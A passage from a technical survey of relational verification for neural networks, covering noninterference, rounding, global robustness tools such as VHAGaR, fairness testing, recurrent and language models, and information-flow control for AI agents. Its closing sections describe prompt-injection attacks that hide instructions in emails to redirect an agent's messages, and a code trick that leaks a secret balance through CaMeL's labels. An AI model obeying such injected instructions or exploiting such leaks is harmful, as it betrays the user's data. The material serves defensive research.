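Ordinary training can also produce such pockets. Uddin and colleagues found none in networks with two or three inputs. Among 160 networks with four or five inputs, however, three edits passed tests on a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the checks on B, but still left A active somewhere. Two million random inputs missed these pockets, so at 95% confidence the pockets cover less than 1.5 millionths of the domain. Ordinary use would rarely reach a pocket this small, but an attacker who can analyse the weights might find it, as the solver did.

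### Rounding can bring the dependence back

The exact solver does not model rounding. Consider the network

f(p, s) = ReLU(p + s) − ReLU(s), with p and s between 0 and 1.

In exact arithmetic, the output is p, whatever s is. In standard double-precision arithmetic, an input of p = 0.1 produces 0.1 when s = 0 but 0.10000000000000009 when s = 1, so someone who sees all the digits can tell the two secrets apart.

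A safety margin usually solves the problem of rounding error. Uddin and colleagues estimate that rounding changes their networks' outputs by at most about 10⁻¹³, so if an output is proved to stay below −10⁻⁹, it also stays negative in the running program. A proof without a margin may not hold for the program. Uddin and colleagues constructed a claim that the solver proves but that the program violates by about 10⁻¹⁶ on roughly a quarter of the region.

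Exact noninterference permits no difference between outputs when only s changes, so a proof of it cannot include a margin for rounding error. If rounding changes each output by at most e, a proof that s has no influence in exact arithmetic guarantees only that the computed outputs differ by at most 2e. Cutting every path from s with weights of 0 gives a stronger guarantee for the running program, because any finite number multiplied by 0 is exactly 0.

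### Allowing a small dependence

Most trained networks fail exact noninterference even without rounding, because any correlation between the secret and the rest of the training data is enough to break it, as Wurm notes. An influence of exactly 0 is therefore realistic mainly after an edit or in a network designed without a path from s.

Campion, Mastroeni and Urban (2025), in *Relating Distances and Abstractions*, define a more tolerant requirement called partial abstract noninterference. Let η(x) be a chosen property of the input and ρ(y) a chosen property of the output. The requirement is

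for all x, x′: if η(x) = η(x′), then ρ(f(x)) and ρ(f(x′)) differ by at most ε.

If η keeps p and discards s, and ρ keeps the whole output, this means the influence is at most ε. Other choices of ρ can model an observer who sees only part of the output, such as the predicted class.

They also relate this property to the precision of static analysis, which computes with properties such as η(x) instead of exact inputs. If replacing x by η(x) changes the observed result by at most ε, then any two inputs with the same property give results at most 2ε apart, because both results are within ε of the one computed from that property.

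The same reasoning makes it simpler to bound influence. If f(p, s) is always within ε of f(p, s₀) for a fixed reference secret s₀, then the influence is at most 2ε. To prove this, the solver has to vary only one secret instead of two. When ε = 0, the check is equivalent to comparing every pair of secrets.

*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) connects this work to robustness. It shows that a Lipschitz condition on such properties implies partial abstract noninterference for every ε, whatever the Lipschitz constant. If two inputs have the same property, the distance between their properties is 0, so the Lipschitz bound is also 0.

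### Static analysis of input usage

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents an analysis that tries to prove only that changing a sensitive input never changes the predicted class. Where this fails, the analysis describes and measures the part of the input space with biased behaviour.

*Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* (Urban, 2025) applies the method to a runway-overrun warning network in a collaboration with Airbus. The network has 12 ReLUs and six inputs, including the aircraft's weight, speed and altitude. It recommends either landing or going around for another approach. Changing only the altitude must never change the recommendation.

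The analysis divides the input space into parts without restricting the altitude. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes bounds through the network for each part. If only one recommendation is possible, that part is safe.
2. It groups the remaining parts by which neurons are known to be on or off, so that parts with the same pattern can share the next step.
3. It works backwards from each recommendation to the inputs that could produce it.
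4. It ignores the altitude and checks whether the inputs for different recommendations overlap. If they do, it raises an alarm, which may be false.

With interval bounds and a coarse division, the analysis covered 46.9% of the input space in about 0.1 seconds. Combining several kinds of bounds raised this to 90.6%, and a finer division raised it to 100% in about two seconds.

Larger networks are much harder:

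| ReLUs | Share of the whole input space analysed | Time | Time for a region covering 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 61.3% | 10 h 25 min | 4 min |
| 320 | 24.2% | 9 h 42 min | 21 min |
| 1,280 | 0% | over 13 h | 3 h 32 min |

*Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) measures how much the output of an ordinary program depends on each input. It uses two measures, Outcomes and Range. Outcomes is the largest number of different outputs that changing one input can produce while all other inputs stay fixed, and Range is the largest distance between two such outputs. For a program with one numerical output, Range is the same as influence.

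One example is a landing alarm that computes a risk from 0 to 3 from the angle of approach and the speed:

| Angle | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Changing the speed can produce up to three different outputs, at most 2 apart. Changing the angle can produce only two, but they can be 3 apart. Speed therefore matters more when measured by Outcomes, and angle when measured by Range.

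The analysis works backwards from the outputs instead of trying every input. Risks 0, 1 and 2 all require angle 1, so their sets of inputs overlap when speed is ignored, which shows that changing the speed alone can produce all three. The sets that the analysis computes may be too large, so its results can be too high but never too low. When Mazzucato and colleagues allowed every angle from −4 to 4, it returned 3 for both measures and both inputs. Splitting the range at 0 lowered both results for speed to 2. They suggest using such measures to extend work on the fairness of neural networks but do not test any networks.

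### Counting how much an output reveals

Influence measures how far the output moves, which can be very different from how much the output reveals about the secret input. Suppose the secret s is a whole number from 0 to 255, with all values equally likely. The output 0.001·s has an influence of only 0.255 but reveals all 8 bits of the secret. The output ReLU(100 − 100·s) is 100 if s = 0 and 0 otherwise, so its influence is 100, but it reveals only about 0.04 bits on average.

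For ordinary programs, researchers often compute leakage by counting. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) describes a method that translates a C program into a logical formula, adds the output that an observer has seen, and counts the inputs that satisfy the combined formula. If 32 of 256 equally likely secrets fit the output, the observer has learned 8 − 5 = 3 bits. The programs in such studies have often been small. *NIFuzz* (2025) cites a 2010 tool whose developers tested it on six fragments of real programs and proved leaks of up to 7 bits.

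Counting inputs is possible for networks that use only finitely many values. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) translates binarized networks into logical formulas without changing the number of solutions. Exact counting is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, so the method estimates the count, with a chosen limit on the error and on the probability of exceeding it. Its applications include fairness, robustness and hidden triggers. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues count how many inputs near a given one change the output of a network with rounded values. That count measures robustness, but not how much the output reveals about a secret.

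In principle, one could measure partial noninterference with a similar count, by joining two copies of a network and counting the combinations of p, s and s′ for which their outputs differ. Wurm wrote in September 2026 that nobody had studied the counting versions of noninterference and the related security problems. He expects those that are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks to become #P-complete when the task is to count violations.

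## Searching for pairs of inputs that break a property

A pair of inputs that violates a requirement on two executions shows that the network does not meet that requirement, and it also limits what a verifier can prove. If two close inputs produce outputs that differ by 1, the network is not globally robust for any tolerance below 1.

A failed search does not prove that the property holds. Uddin and colleagues showed that a network can pass any finite set of tests and still break the property on inputs between the tested ones. Searching is still worthwhile because it usually takes much less computation than a proof, and a verifier can use the pairs found by the search to get closer to the exact answer.

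### Gradient search

Let D = N(x′) − N(x) be the output difference for a pair (x, x′). Gradient search tries to make D large:

1. Choose a starting pair that meets the conditions on the inputs.
2. Move x′ in the direction that raises N fastest and x in the direction that lowers N fastest. With step size s, x′ becomes x′ + s·∇N(x′) and x becomes x − s·∇N(x), where ∇N is the gradient.
3. Project the new pair back onto the permitted pairs. For global robustness, move any coordinate outside the domain to the nearest limit. Wherever x and x′ are still more than ε apart, move both towards each other by half the excess.
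4. Record the best pair so far and return to step 2, until D exceeds the tolerance or time runs out.

Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(10x − 5) − ReLU(10x − 6) for x between 0 and 1,

with inputs at most 0.1 apart. It is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.6 and stays there. Suppose the search starts at (0.46, 0.56) with s = 0.004. The slope is 0 at the first input and 10 at the second, so only x′ moves, from 0.56 to 0.60. The inputs are now 0.14 apart, and the projection moves each of them by 0.02.

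| Pair | f(x) | f(x′) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.46, 0.56) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.48, 0.58) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.50, 0.60) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No pair does better, because the slope is never more than 10. But the step size matters. With s = 0.01, the search jumps back and forth between (0.46, 0.56) and (0.51, 0.61) and never gets a difference above 0.9.

A search that starts at the pair (0.2, 0.3) never moves, because the function is flat around both inputs and both gradients are 0. It finds a difference of 0, although the true maximum is 1. Random restarts help. If the starting inputs are exactly 0.1 apart and their position is random, about 22% of starts have a non-zero gradient, so the probability that all ten of ten starts stall is about 8%.

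Many attacks simplify the search by keeping x fixed, as Wang and colleagues did in their attacks on dataset images. Such an attack cannot find a more vulnerable x.

### The smallest safe margin

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, by Anan Kabaha and Dana Drachsler Cohen, presents VHAGaR, a tool for analysing classifiers that combines a search over both inputs with an exact proof method. Its definition of global robustness exempts inputs near the border between two classes, as do the confidence-based definitions of Athavale and colleagues. Their definitions use softmax to measure confidence, while VHAGaR's uses the margin, which is how far a class's score exceeds the highest other score.

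A classifier is robust at margin m for class c if no permitted perturbation changes the class of any input whose margin for c is at least m. VHAGaR searches for the smallest such m, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the minimal globally robust bound. In the classifier that gives class A the score x and class B the score 0, the margin of A is x. If a perturbation can change x by at most 0.1, it can bring inputs with margins up to 0.1 to the border, but none with larger margins, so the bound is 0.1.

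This definition contains a "for all" over a continuous range of inputs, which a MILP solver cannot handle directly. VHAGaR therefore asks the opposite question: what is the largest margin an input can have if some perturbation still changes its class? The two answers differ only by the smallest step between numbers that the computer can represent. For each possible wrong class t, the program is

maximise m

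subject to these constraints:

- x′ is the result of applying a permitted perturbation to x.
- In the first copy of the network, the score of c is at least m above every other score.
- In the second copy, t has the highest score.

Both copies use the exact big-M encoding, and x can be any image. The largest result over all t is the answer for class c.

Every violating pair the solver finds gives a lower bound on this answer, namely the margin of x. The solver gets an upper bound by relaxing the cases it has not yet settled. Both bounds remain valid if a user stops the solver early. Inputs with margins above the upper bound are proved safe, and there is a violating pair in which the margin of x equals the lower bound.

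### Using the order between the copies

VHAGaR speeds up the solver by determining which copy of a neuron has the larger value. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. A first-layer neuron that does not receive this pixel has the same value in both copies, so the copies can share one binary variable. If a neuron receives the pixel with a positive weight, blackening the pixel can only lower its value. The neuron therefore cannot be off in the first copy and on in the second, which rules out one of the four on/off combinations.

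The signs of the weights carry this information into later layers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give an example with six hidden neurons, where three have equal values in both copies and the other three have a known order. This reduces the number of on-off combinations from 4⁶ = 4,096 to 2³·3³ = 216.

When the weights do not determine which copy of a neuron has the larger value, VHAGaR compares the neuron's ranges in the two copies. If the ranges overlap but a fixed order is still possible, it solves small optimisation problems to check whether the difference can change sign. Wang and colleagues bound the size of each difference and use the bound in a relaxation, whereas VHAGaR uses only the sign and keeps every ReLU exact. If a perturbation can raise or lower each pixel independently, the two inputs have no fixed order for VHAGaR to start from.

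### Attacking an unknown input

VHAGaR's "hyper-adversarial attack" starts from 10,000 images that the network assigns to class c, taken from a dataset and random noise. It uses many images because, unlike an ordinary attack, it has no given image to start from. The images cover a wide range of margins, so some are likely to be near the unknown answer.

For every image xᵢ, the attack changes both the image and its perturbation by gradient steps. It tries to increase

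margin of c at xᵢ − λᵢ · (margin of c at the perturbed copy of xᵢ).

The first term favours images that the network classifies confidently, and the second favours perturbations that cause errors. These goals conflict, so VHAGaR adjusts the weight λᵢ to give the second term slightly more influence until the perturbed copy is misclassified, and then gives the first term more influence. In a small example with six images, the margins start at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and all converge to the correct answer, 2.

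The best pair gives the MILP solver a lower bound, so the solver can skip every case that contains only smaller margins. VHAGaR also finds the ReLUs that are on in more than 95% of the successful images, or off in more than 95%, and suggests these values to the solver as a starting point. The suggestions can save time but cannot make the result wrong.

### Run times and gaps

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six main networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR10. The tests covered seven kinds of perturbation: independent pixel changes, brightness, contrast, black squares, patches, shifts and rotations. The solver had three hours for each pair of classes.

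The next table gives some of the average bounds as percentages of the largest margin the network can produce for the class. For comparison, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran Marabou with a binary search over m.

| Network | Perturbation | VHAGaR | Time | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 min | 54–154% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 min | 3–181% |
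| MNIST, 550 neurons | 9 × 9 black square near the centre | 36% | 1.2 min | 10–195% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 min | 0–304% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | shift by 1 to 3 pixels each way | 99% | 3.5 min | 0–302% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | brightness raised by up to 0.1 | 17–52% | 118 min | 14–130% |
| CIFAR10, 664 neurons | 9 × 9 patch near the centre | 51–62% | 63 min | 1–313% |

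Marabou proved nothing useful in these tests because its upper bounds were above 100%, and no input has a margin that large. VHAGaR often found the answer to within a percentage point. Its speed depends on more than the network's size. For pixel changes of up to 0.05, it solved the network with 2,077 neurons in five minutes but ran out of time on the one with 550.

Most of VHAGaR's speed comes from the order constraints between the copies. In a separate test on two of the MNIST networks, removing the attack made VHAGaR 1.7 times slower, and removing both the attack and the order constraints made it 78.6 times slower. For a 3 × 3 black square on the network with 550 neurons, VHAGaR found the exact bound of 9% in under a minute, with or without the attack. With neither the attack nor the order constraints, the bounds were still 4% and 24% after three hours.

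Some errors are easier to cause than others. On the network with 550 neurons, a 5 × 5 black square near the centre can change the classification from 5 to 4 only if the margin is at most 2, but can change it from 5 to 0 for some images with margins as high as 13.

### Pairs that a relaxation proposes

A verifier that uses relaxations also produces candidate pairs. When its bound is too loose for a proof, the solution of the linear program contains two inputs that seem to break the property. The pair may be a false alarm, so SABRE, the tool by Fukuda and colleagues, checks it on the real network before splitting the problem further.

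A network can violate the requirement even when the pair found by a relaxation is spurious. For example, with a tolerance of 0.9, f violates the requirement at the pair (0.5, 0.6). A linear program with triangle relaxations and bounds on differences correctly shows that the output can change by at most 1. But it may return (0.1, 0.2) as the pair that reaches this maximum, because the triangle allows ReLU(10x − 5) to be 1 at x = 0.2, although the real outputs for both inputs are 0.

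Splitting on the signs of the individual neurons solves the problem here. In the case where x ≤ 0.5 and x′ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the output difference is exactly 10x′ − 5, so the program has to return (0.5, 0.6). Splitting on the direction of the change does not help, because the program can still return (0.1, 0.2) when x′ is larger than x, and a gradient search from that pair would stall too. SABRE splits only on differences, so it can fail to find a violating pair as well as a proof.

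*SMiLE*, the 2025 training method that builds relational properties into a network, uses proposed pairs without checking them. It splits the network into a large part and a simple output part, and clips the values that pass between them to limits computed by two small auxiliary models. A solver looks for the pair with the largest violation, ignoring the large part and allowing any values within the limits. Training penalises this pair until it satisfies the property, and the solver then looks for another.

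After ordinary training, SMiLE keeps adjusting the weights until the solver proves that no pair violates the property. The proof covers the finished network because that network also clips its values. Some of the pairs that SMiLE corrects during this process may not violate the property in the real network. Correcting them does not weaken the guarantee, but it can restrict the network more than necessary and reduce its accuracy.

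### Testing without a proof

Metamorphic testing needs neither gradients nor a solver. The tester takes an input, changes it in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, and compares the model's outputs on the two inputs. For a model that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, the tester can increase the number of previous convictions, leave everything else the same, and check that the predicted risk does not fall.

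*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) introduced Nomos, a language for writing requirements on k executions of a model. Nomos turns each requirement into a program that creates groups of k inputs, runs the model on them and reports violations. It can test models that are too large for any verifier. A related method, differential testing, gives the same input to two models, such as a network and its compressed version, and checks whether their answers differ.

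*Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (2023) extended Nomos to models that translate programs from one language to another. If the model returns N candidates for each of k inputs, Nomos reports a violation only when all Nᵏ combinations break the requirement. With two inputs and five candidates each, all 25 combinations have to fail. This avoids reporting violations that another candidate would have resolved, but it can miss inconsistencies between the model's first answers.

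Fairness testing looks for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, but receive different decisions. If the attribute has only a few values, the tester can try all of them for a given person, so the hard part is finding a person whose decision changes with the attribute. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) explains that an ordinary adversarial attack is unsuitable because changing one person's data enough to flip the decision tends to flip it for the near-identical counterpart too. Its method, ADF, therefore uses the gradients at both inputs to look for a change that leads to different decisions for the two people.

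Later tools address some of ADF's weaknesses:

- *MAFT* (2024) estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so the tester does not need the weights. It groups the data into clusters and starts from each in turn, which makes the violating pairs more varied.
- *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares many versions of one person at once and looks for the person whose versions fall into the largest number of groups with different outcomes.
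- NeuronFair concentrates on biased neurons to reduce the problem of vanishing gradients, according to *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

The 2025 paper adds that methods with full access to the network often fail to produce natural examples. A tester may find a discriminatory pair of inputs that don't describe plausible people.

### Does an unrealistic pair matter?

VHAGaR has the same difficulty, because its x can be any image, including noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen argue that excluding meaningless images would require a formal definition of a meaningful one, which generally does not exist. A proof for all images also covers the meaningful ones, but their results show how much this can cost. The next table again gives averages as percentages of the largest possible margin:

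| Network and perturbation | Bound for all images | Highest margin at which a dataset image fails | Highest margin of any dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons, 5 × 5 black square in a corner | 9% | 0% | 30% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons, 9 × 9 black square near the centre | 36% | 9% | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons, each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 12% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons, 5 × 5 black square in a corner | 17% | 0.2% | 46% |

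Handwritten digits in MNIST normally have black corners, so blackening a corner leaves them unchanged. The violating pairs in the first row come from images with bright corners, which a digit reader would rarely be given. In the second row, the guarantee starts at a margin of 36%, but the most confidently classified dataset image reaches only 30%, so on average the guarantee covers none of the dataset images. A threshold just above 9% would be enough for the images in the dataset, but nobody has proved this for new images.

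Whether such pairs matter depends on who chooses the inputs. An attacker who can submit any file can submit a noise image, so a violation on noise images is a real weakness. If the inputs come from a camera that the attacker can disturb only slightly, a violation on a pair of noise images is little evidence of risk. It may still be worth studying, because the same fault could affect ordinary images.

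The simplest way to keep pairs realistic is to restrict them to a small region around known data, as SABRE does, but this gives no guarantee outside that region. *VeriFlow* (2024) instead uses a flow model, an invertible network trained to turn simple random vectors into realistic data. In its experiments on digits, counterexamples found without the flow model were noise that the classifier labelled with high confidence, while those found with it were unusual but recognisable digits.

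Those experiments concern single executions, but the idea extends to pairs. If G is the flow model, a verifier can set x = G(z) and x′ = G(z) + τ, where τ is a small disturbance. This requires only x to look realistic, which suits cases where an attacker disturbs a camera's images. In fairness checks, the two inputs describe people, and both should be plausible. *Latent Imitator* (2023) searches a generative model's internal representation of the data for discriminatory examples, near an approximation of the decision boundary. It needs no access to the tested model's weights.

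A generative model makes a search more relevant but weakens a proof. The verifier has to encode G's layers along with the two copies of the classifier, and the proof covers only inputs that G can produce from the permitted values of z. If G never learned to produce a rare but genuine style of handwritten 7, the proof does not cover it.

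## Recurrent networks, language models and agents

The networks so far process their whole input in one pass. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a series of motion-sensor readings, one item at a time. It applies the same group of neurons, called a cell, at every step and passes the result on to the next step:

a(t) = W·h(t − 1) + V·x(t) + b, h(t) = σ(a(t)).

Here x(t) is the item at step t, h(t) is the hidden state, and σ is a function such as the sigmoid.

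A verifier can turn a recurrent network into a feed-forward network for a sequence of T items by copying its cell T times, with all copies sharing the same weights. Comparing k executions takes kT copies, so two executions of 50 steps need 100. The hidden state links consecutive steps within an execution, and the condition on the inputs links the same step in different executions.

### Carrying differences from step to step

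As in a feed-forward network, the constant cancels in the difference between two executions:

Δa(t) = W·Δh(t − 1) + V·Δx(t).

Each step thus inherits the difference from the previous step and adds the difference between the current inputs.

Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *DiffRNN* to compare two recurrent networks with slightly different weights on the same input. As in ReluDiff, the changed weights add to the difference between the networks, but in a recurrent network they do so at every time step.

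The sigmoid turns Δa into Δh = σ(a + Δa) − σ(a). Δh increases with Δa, so its extreme values occur at the ends of Δa's range. For a fixed positive Δa, Δh is largest at a = −Δa/2 and decreases on both sides. DiffRNN can therefore find the extreme values in this step by distinguishing 12 cases, without a solver.

Many recurrent networks use a more complicated cell, the LSTM, which multiplies hidden values together. For these networks, DiffRNN has to bound differences of products, such as σ(a′)·tanh(b′) − σ(a)·tanh(b). It searches for the extreme values numerically and uses a solver to check the resulting bounds. If the solver cannot confirm a bound, DiffRNN widens it slightly and tries again.

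In an example with two hidden neurons and two time steps, Mohammadinejad and colleagues rounded all weights to whole numbers. DiffRNN proved that the rounding changes the output by between −0.34 and 0.54. POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, gave bounds of −1.91 and 1.93 when the two networks were combined into one. It could not prove that the outputs of a network and an identical copy differ by less than 2.

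### How errors build up over a sequence

Suppose each step multiplies the bound on the difference by g and the relaxation adds an error e. Starting from zero, the bound after T steps is

e·(1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−1)).

With e = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.05 for g = 0.8, 0.5 for g = 1 and about 455 for g = 1.2. The last bound is useless because two sigmoid outputs never differ by more than 1.

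The factor g depends on the weights and on the slope of σ. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so a neuron that feeds back into itself with weight 4 has g = 1 in the worst case. If a(t) is always at least 2, the slope is at most 0.105 and g drops to 0.42. But the verifier can use this smaller factor only if it can prove that a(t) is always at least 2, and its bounds on a(t) tend to loosen as the sequence gets longer.

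Sequences of different lengths cause another problem. If one execution reads an extra item near the start, its step 11 corresponds to step 10 of the other. The verifier then has to find an alignment between the steps, as it does for programs with loops.

### What changes for language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This affects relational verification in three ways.

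Tokens are discrete, so "inputs at most ε apart" no longer describes the changes that matter. One can list the permitted replacements instead, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 12 trillion ways to replace two tokens in a prompt of 100. Allowing small changes to the embeddings avoids the list, but the proofs by Uddin and colleagues covered only changes far smaller than the change from replacing one token.

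Attention multiplies activations by other activations. With fixed weights, a difference between two executions depends only on earlier differences, but for a product

a′b′ − ab = a·Δb + b·Δa + Δa·Δb.

If a and b can be as large as 10 and each changes by at most 0.1, the product can change by 2.01. Bounding the change in the product therefore requires bounds on a and b as well as on their changes, and loose bounds on a and b make the result loose too.

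With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, so a requirement that two answers be equal would fail even for identical prompts. The natural replacement is to require that two prompts produce the same distribution of answers, or nearly the same. A common measure of the difference between two distributions P and P′ is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of |P(y) − P′(y)| over all answers y.

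If the model's output is the list of next-token probabilities, it is a fixed function of the prompt, and the requirement is again a 2-safety property. If the output is the sampled text, no finite set of answers can refute the requirement, because softmax gives every token a positive probability.

Small differences also build up over a long answer. Suppose that after any shared beginning, the next-token distributions for two prompts are at most η apart. The distributions of T-token answers are then at most 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ apart. For η = 0.01 and 100 tokens, this bound is 0.63.

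### A statistical certificate for counterfactual bias

A language model shows counterfactual bias if changing a person's gender or ethnicity in the prompt changes its answer when it should not. Proving the absence of such bias for every prompt is out of reach for large models, but one can estimate how often it occurs:

1. Choose a distribution over pairs of prompts, for example by filling random job applications into a template and changing only the applicant's name.
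2. Fix a test that decides whether two answers differ unacceptably.
3. Draw n pairs independently, run the model on both prompts of each pair, and count the violations.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for p, the probability that a new pair from the same distribution produces a violation.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Uddin and colleagues use to bound the size of the regions that tests miss, suits the last step. If 10 of 100 pairs produce violations, the 95% interval for p is 4.9% to 17.6%. If none of 100 pairs produces a violation, p is below 3% with 95% confidence, and if none of 1,000 does, p is below 0.3% with the same confidence.

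This method needs no access to the weights and works for a model of any size, but its guarantee covers only the chosen distribution and test, and the model with its current settings. It gives no assurance about any particular pair. If p is 0.3% and a company processes a million such pairs, it should expect 3,000 violations. Someone could also deliberately search for prompts that cause violations.

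Random sampling makes the test in step 2 harder to design. Suppose the model recommends an applicant with probability 0.7 under one name and 0.6 under another. If we sample one answer for each name, the two will disagree 46% of the time. Two answers for the same name disagree about as often, 42% of the time for the first name and 48% for the second, so counting disagreements doesn't reveal the bias.

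One solution is to use the same random numbers for both prompts. If the model outputs "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below its probability of "yes", the two answers differ only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7. This happens 10% of the time, which equals the statistical distance. *Compared to What?* (2026) lists several recent methods that share random numbers, and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applied a related method to bias detection.

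Even then, the demographic attribute that the name signals may not be what changes the output. *Compared to What?* points out that benchmarks with paired prompts tacitly attribute every difference to that attribute. A different name also changes the tokens, and some models' outputs might change as much after a harmless change of wording. Running the same test on harmless changes gives a baseline.

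### Labels around the model

An agent is a program that lets a language model call tools, for example to read emails, send messages or pay bills. Its main security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. Training models to ignore such instructions does not guarantee that they will. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

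Information-flow control instead enforces restrictions in the program around the model. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Data that combines several sources inherits the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

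The program has no information about which parts of a prompt influenced the model's answer, so it treats the answer as if all of them did. One untrusted email in the prompt makes the whole answer untrusted. This rule is crude, but it is sound for any network and requires no analysis of individual neurons. *SPA* (2026) describes the same rule for a planner, the language model that chooses which tools to call. The label of the context combines the labels of everything the planner has received, and the system checks this label before every tool call.

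Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES on this principle. To keep the planner's context trusted, FIDES stores untrusted data in variables and shows the planner only their names. Here is one of their examples:

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague | trusted |
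| 2 | The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the emails in variable E | E is untrusted |
| 3 | The planner passes E to a separate language model without tools, and FIDES stores its summary in variable S | S is untrusted |
| 4 | The planner calls the message tool with the colleague's name and S | the call and the recipient are trusted, the text is untrusted |

The policy requires a trusted call and a trusted recipient but permits untrusted text, so FIDES sends the message. If one email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker, the instruction cannot change the recipient, because the planner never receives it. It can still corrupt the summary, because the separate model processes that email.

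In relational terms, if two executions have the same request but different emails, the planner receives the same text in both. Its choices therefore have the same distribution, whatever the network computes.

An ordinary agent would put the emails straight into the planner's context. Label checking would then mark step 4 as untrusted, and the policy would block the message even if no email contained an attack.

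Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted data. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email asks for a meeting, the planner's action must depend on the email's content. FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering "true" or "false" and pass that answer to the planner. A policy may allow this because the attacker controls only one bit of the planner's input. A choice among n options gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits, but the bits add up over repeated answers, so ten true-or-false answers allow 1,024 combinations.

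### What FIDES guarantees

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that any sequence of tool calls the agent actually makes, when applied to two data stores that differ only in their secrets, leaves the same public data in both.

Explicit secrecy rules out copying a secret into a public message, but the agent's choice of calls can still depend on the secret. Suppose an agent publishes a fixed sentence only if a confidential salary is above a threshold. The sentence contains no secret, so explicit secrecy holds, but anyone who sees it can learn that the salary is above the threshold. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has used a tool that might read a secret.

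The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The user's request, the system's instructions, the tool descriptions and the language models themselves are trustworthy.
- The labels are correct. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely.
- The developer has correctly listed which data each tool reads and writes.
- The attacker cannot learn anything from timing or the size of network packets.

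The proof also treats the language model as deterministic.

### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated environments. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded. With checks, three attacks on FIDES still met AgentDojo's criteria for success, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real violation.

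The next table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Average task success over the four environments fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of this loss is intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids for untrusted files. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Hiding data in variables may therefore reduce task success less with better models, but they still cannot complete tasks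 that the policy forbids.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, another agent with labelled data, in 2025. Its planner writes a program for the whole task before seeing any untrusted data, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two ways to leak secrets from CaMeL.

One uses a trick that security researchers have known since the 1970s. In outline:

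```
rich := true;  tmp := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send email to attacker
```

If the balance is high, tmp becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the assignment to rich, so rich stays true and keeps its public label, and the interpreter permits the email. If the balance is low, rich becomes false and the program sends nothing. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance exceeds the threshold.

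The interpreter misses this leak because it observes only one execution, while noninterference is defined over two. To be sound, it must be stricter than any single execution seems to require. Garby and colleagues solve this by stopping the program as soon as a decision based on a secret would change public data, which here happens at the assignment to tmp.

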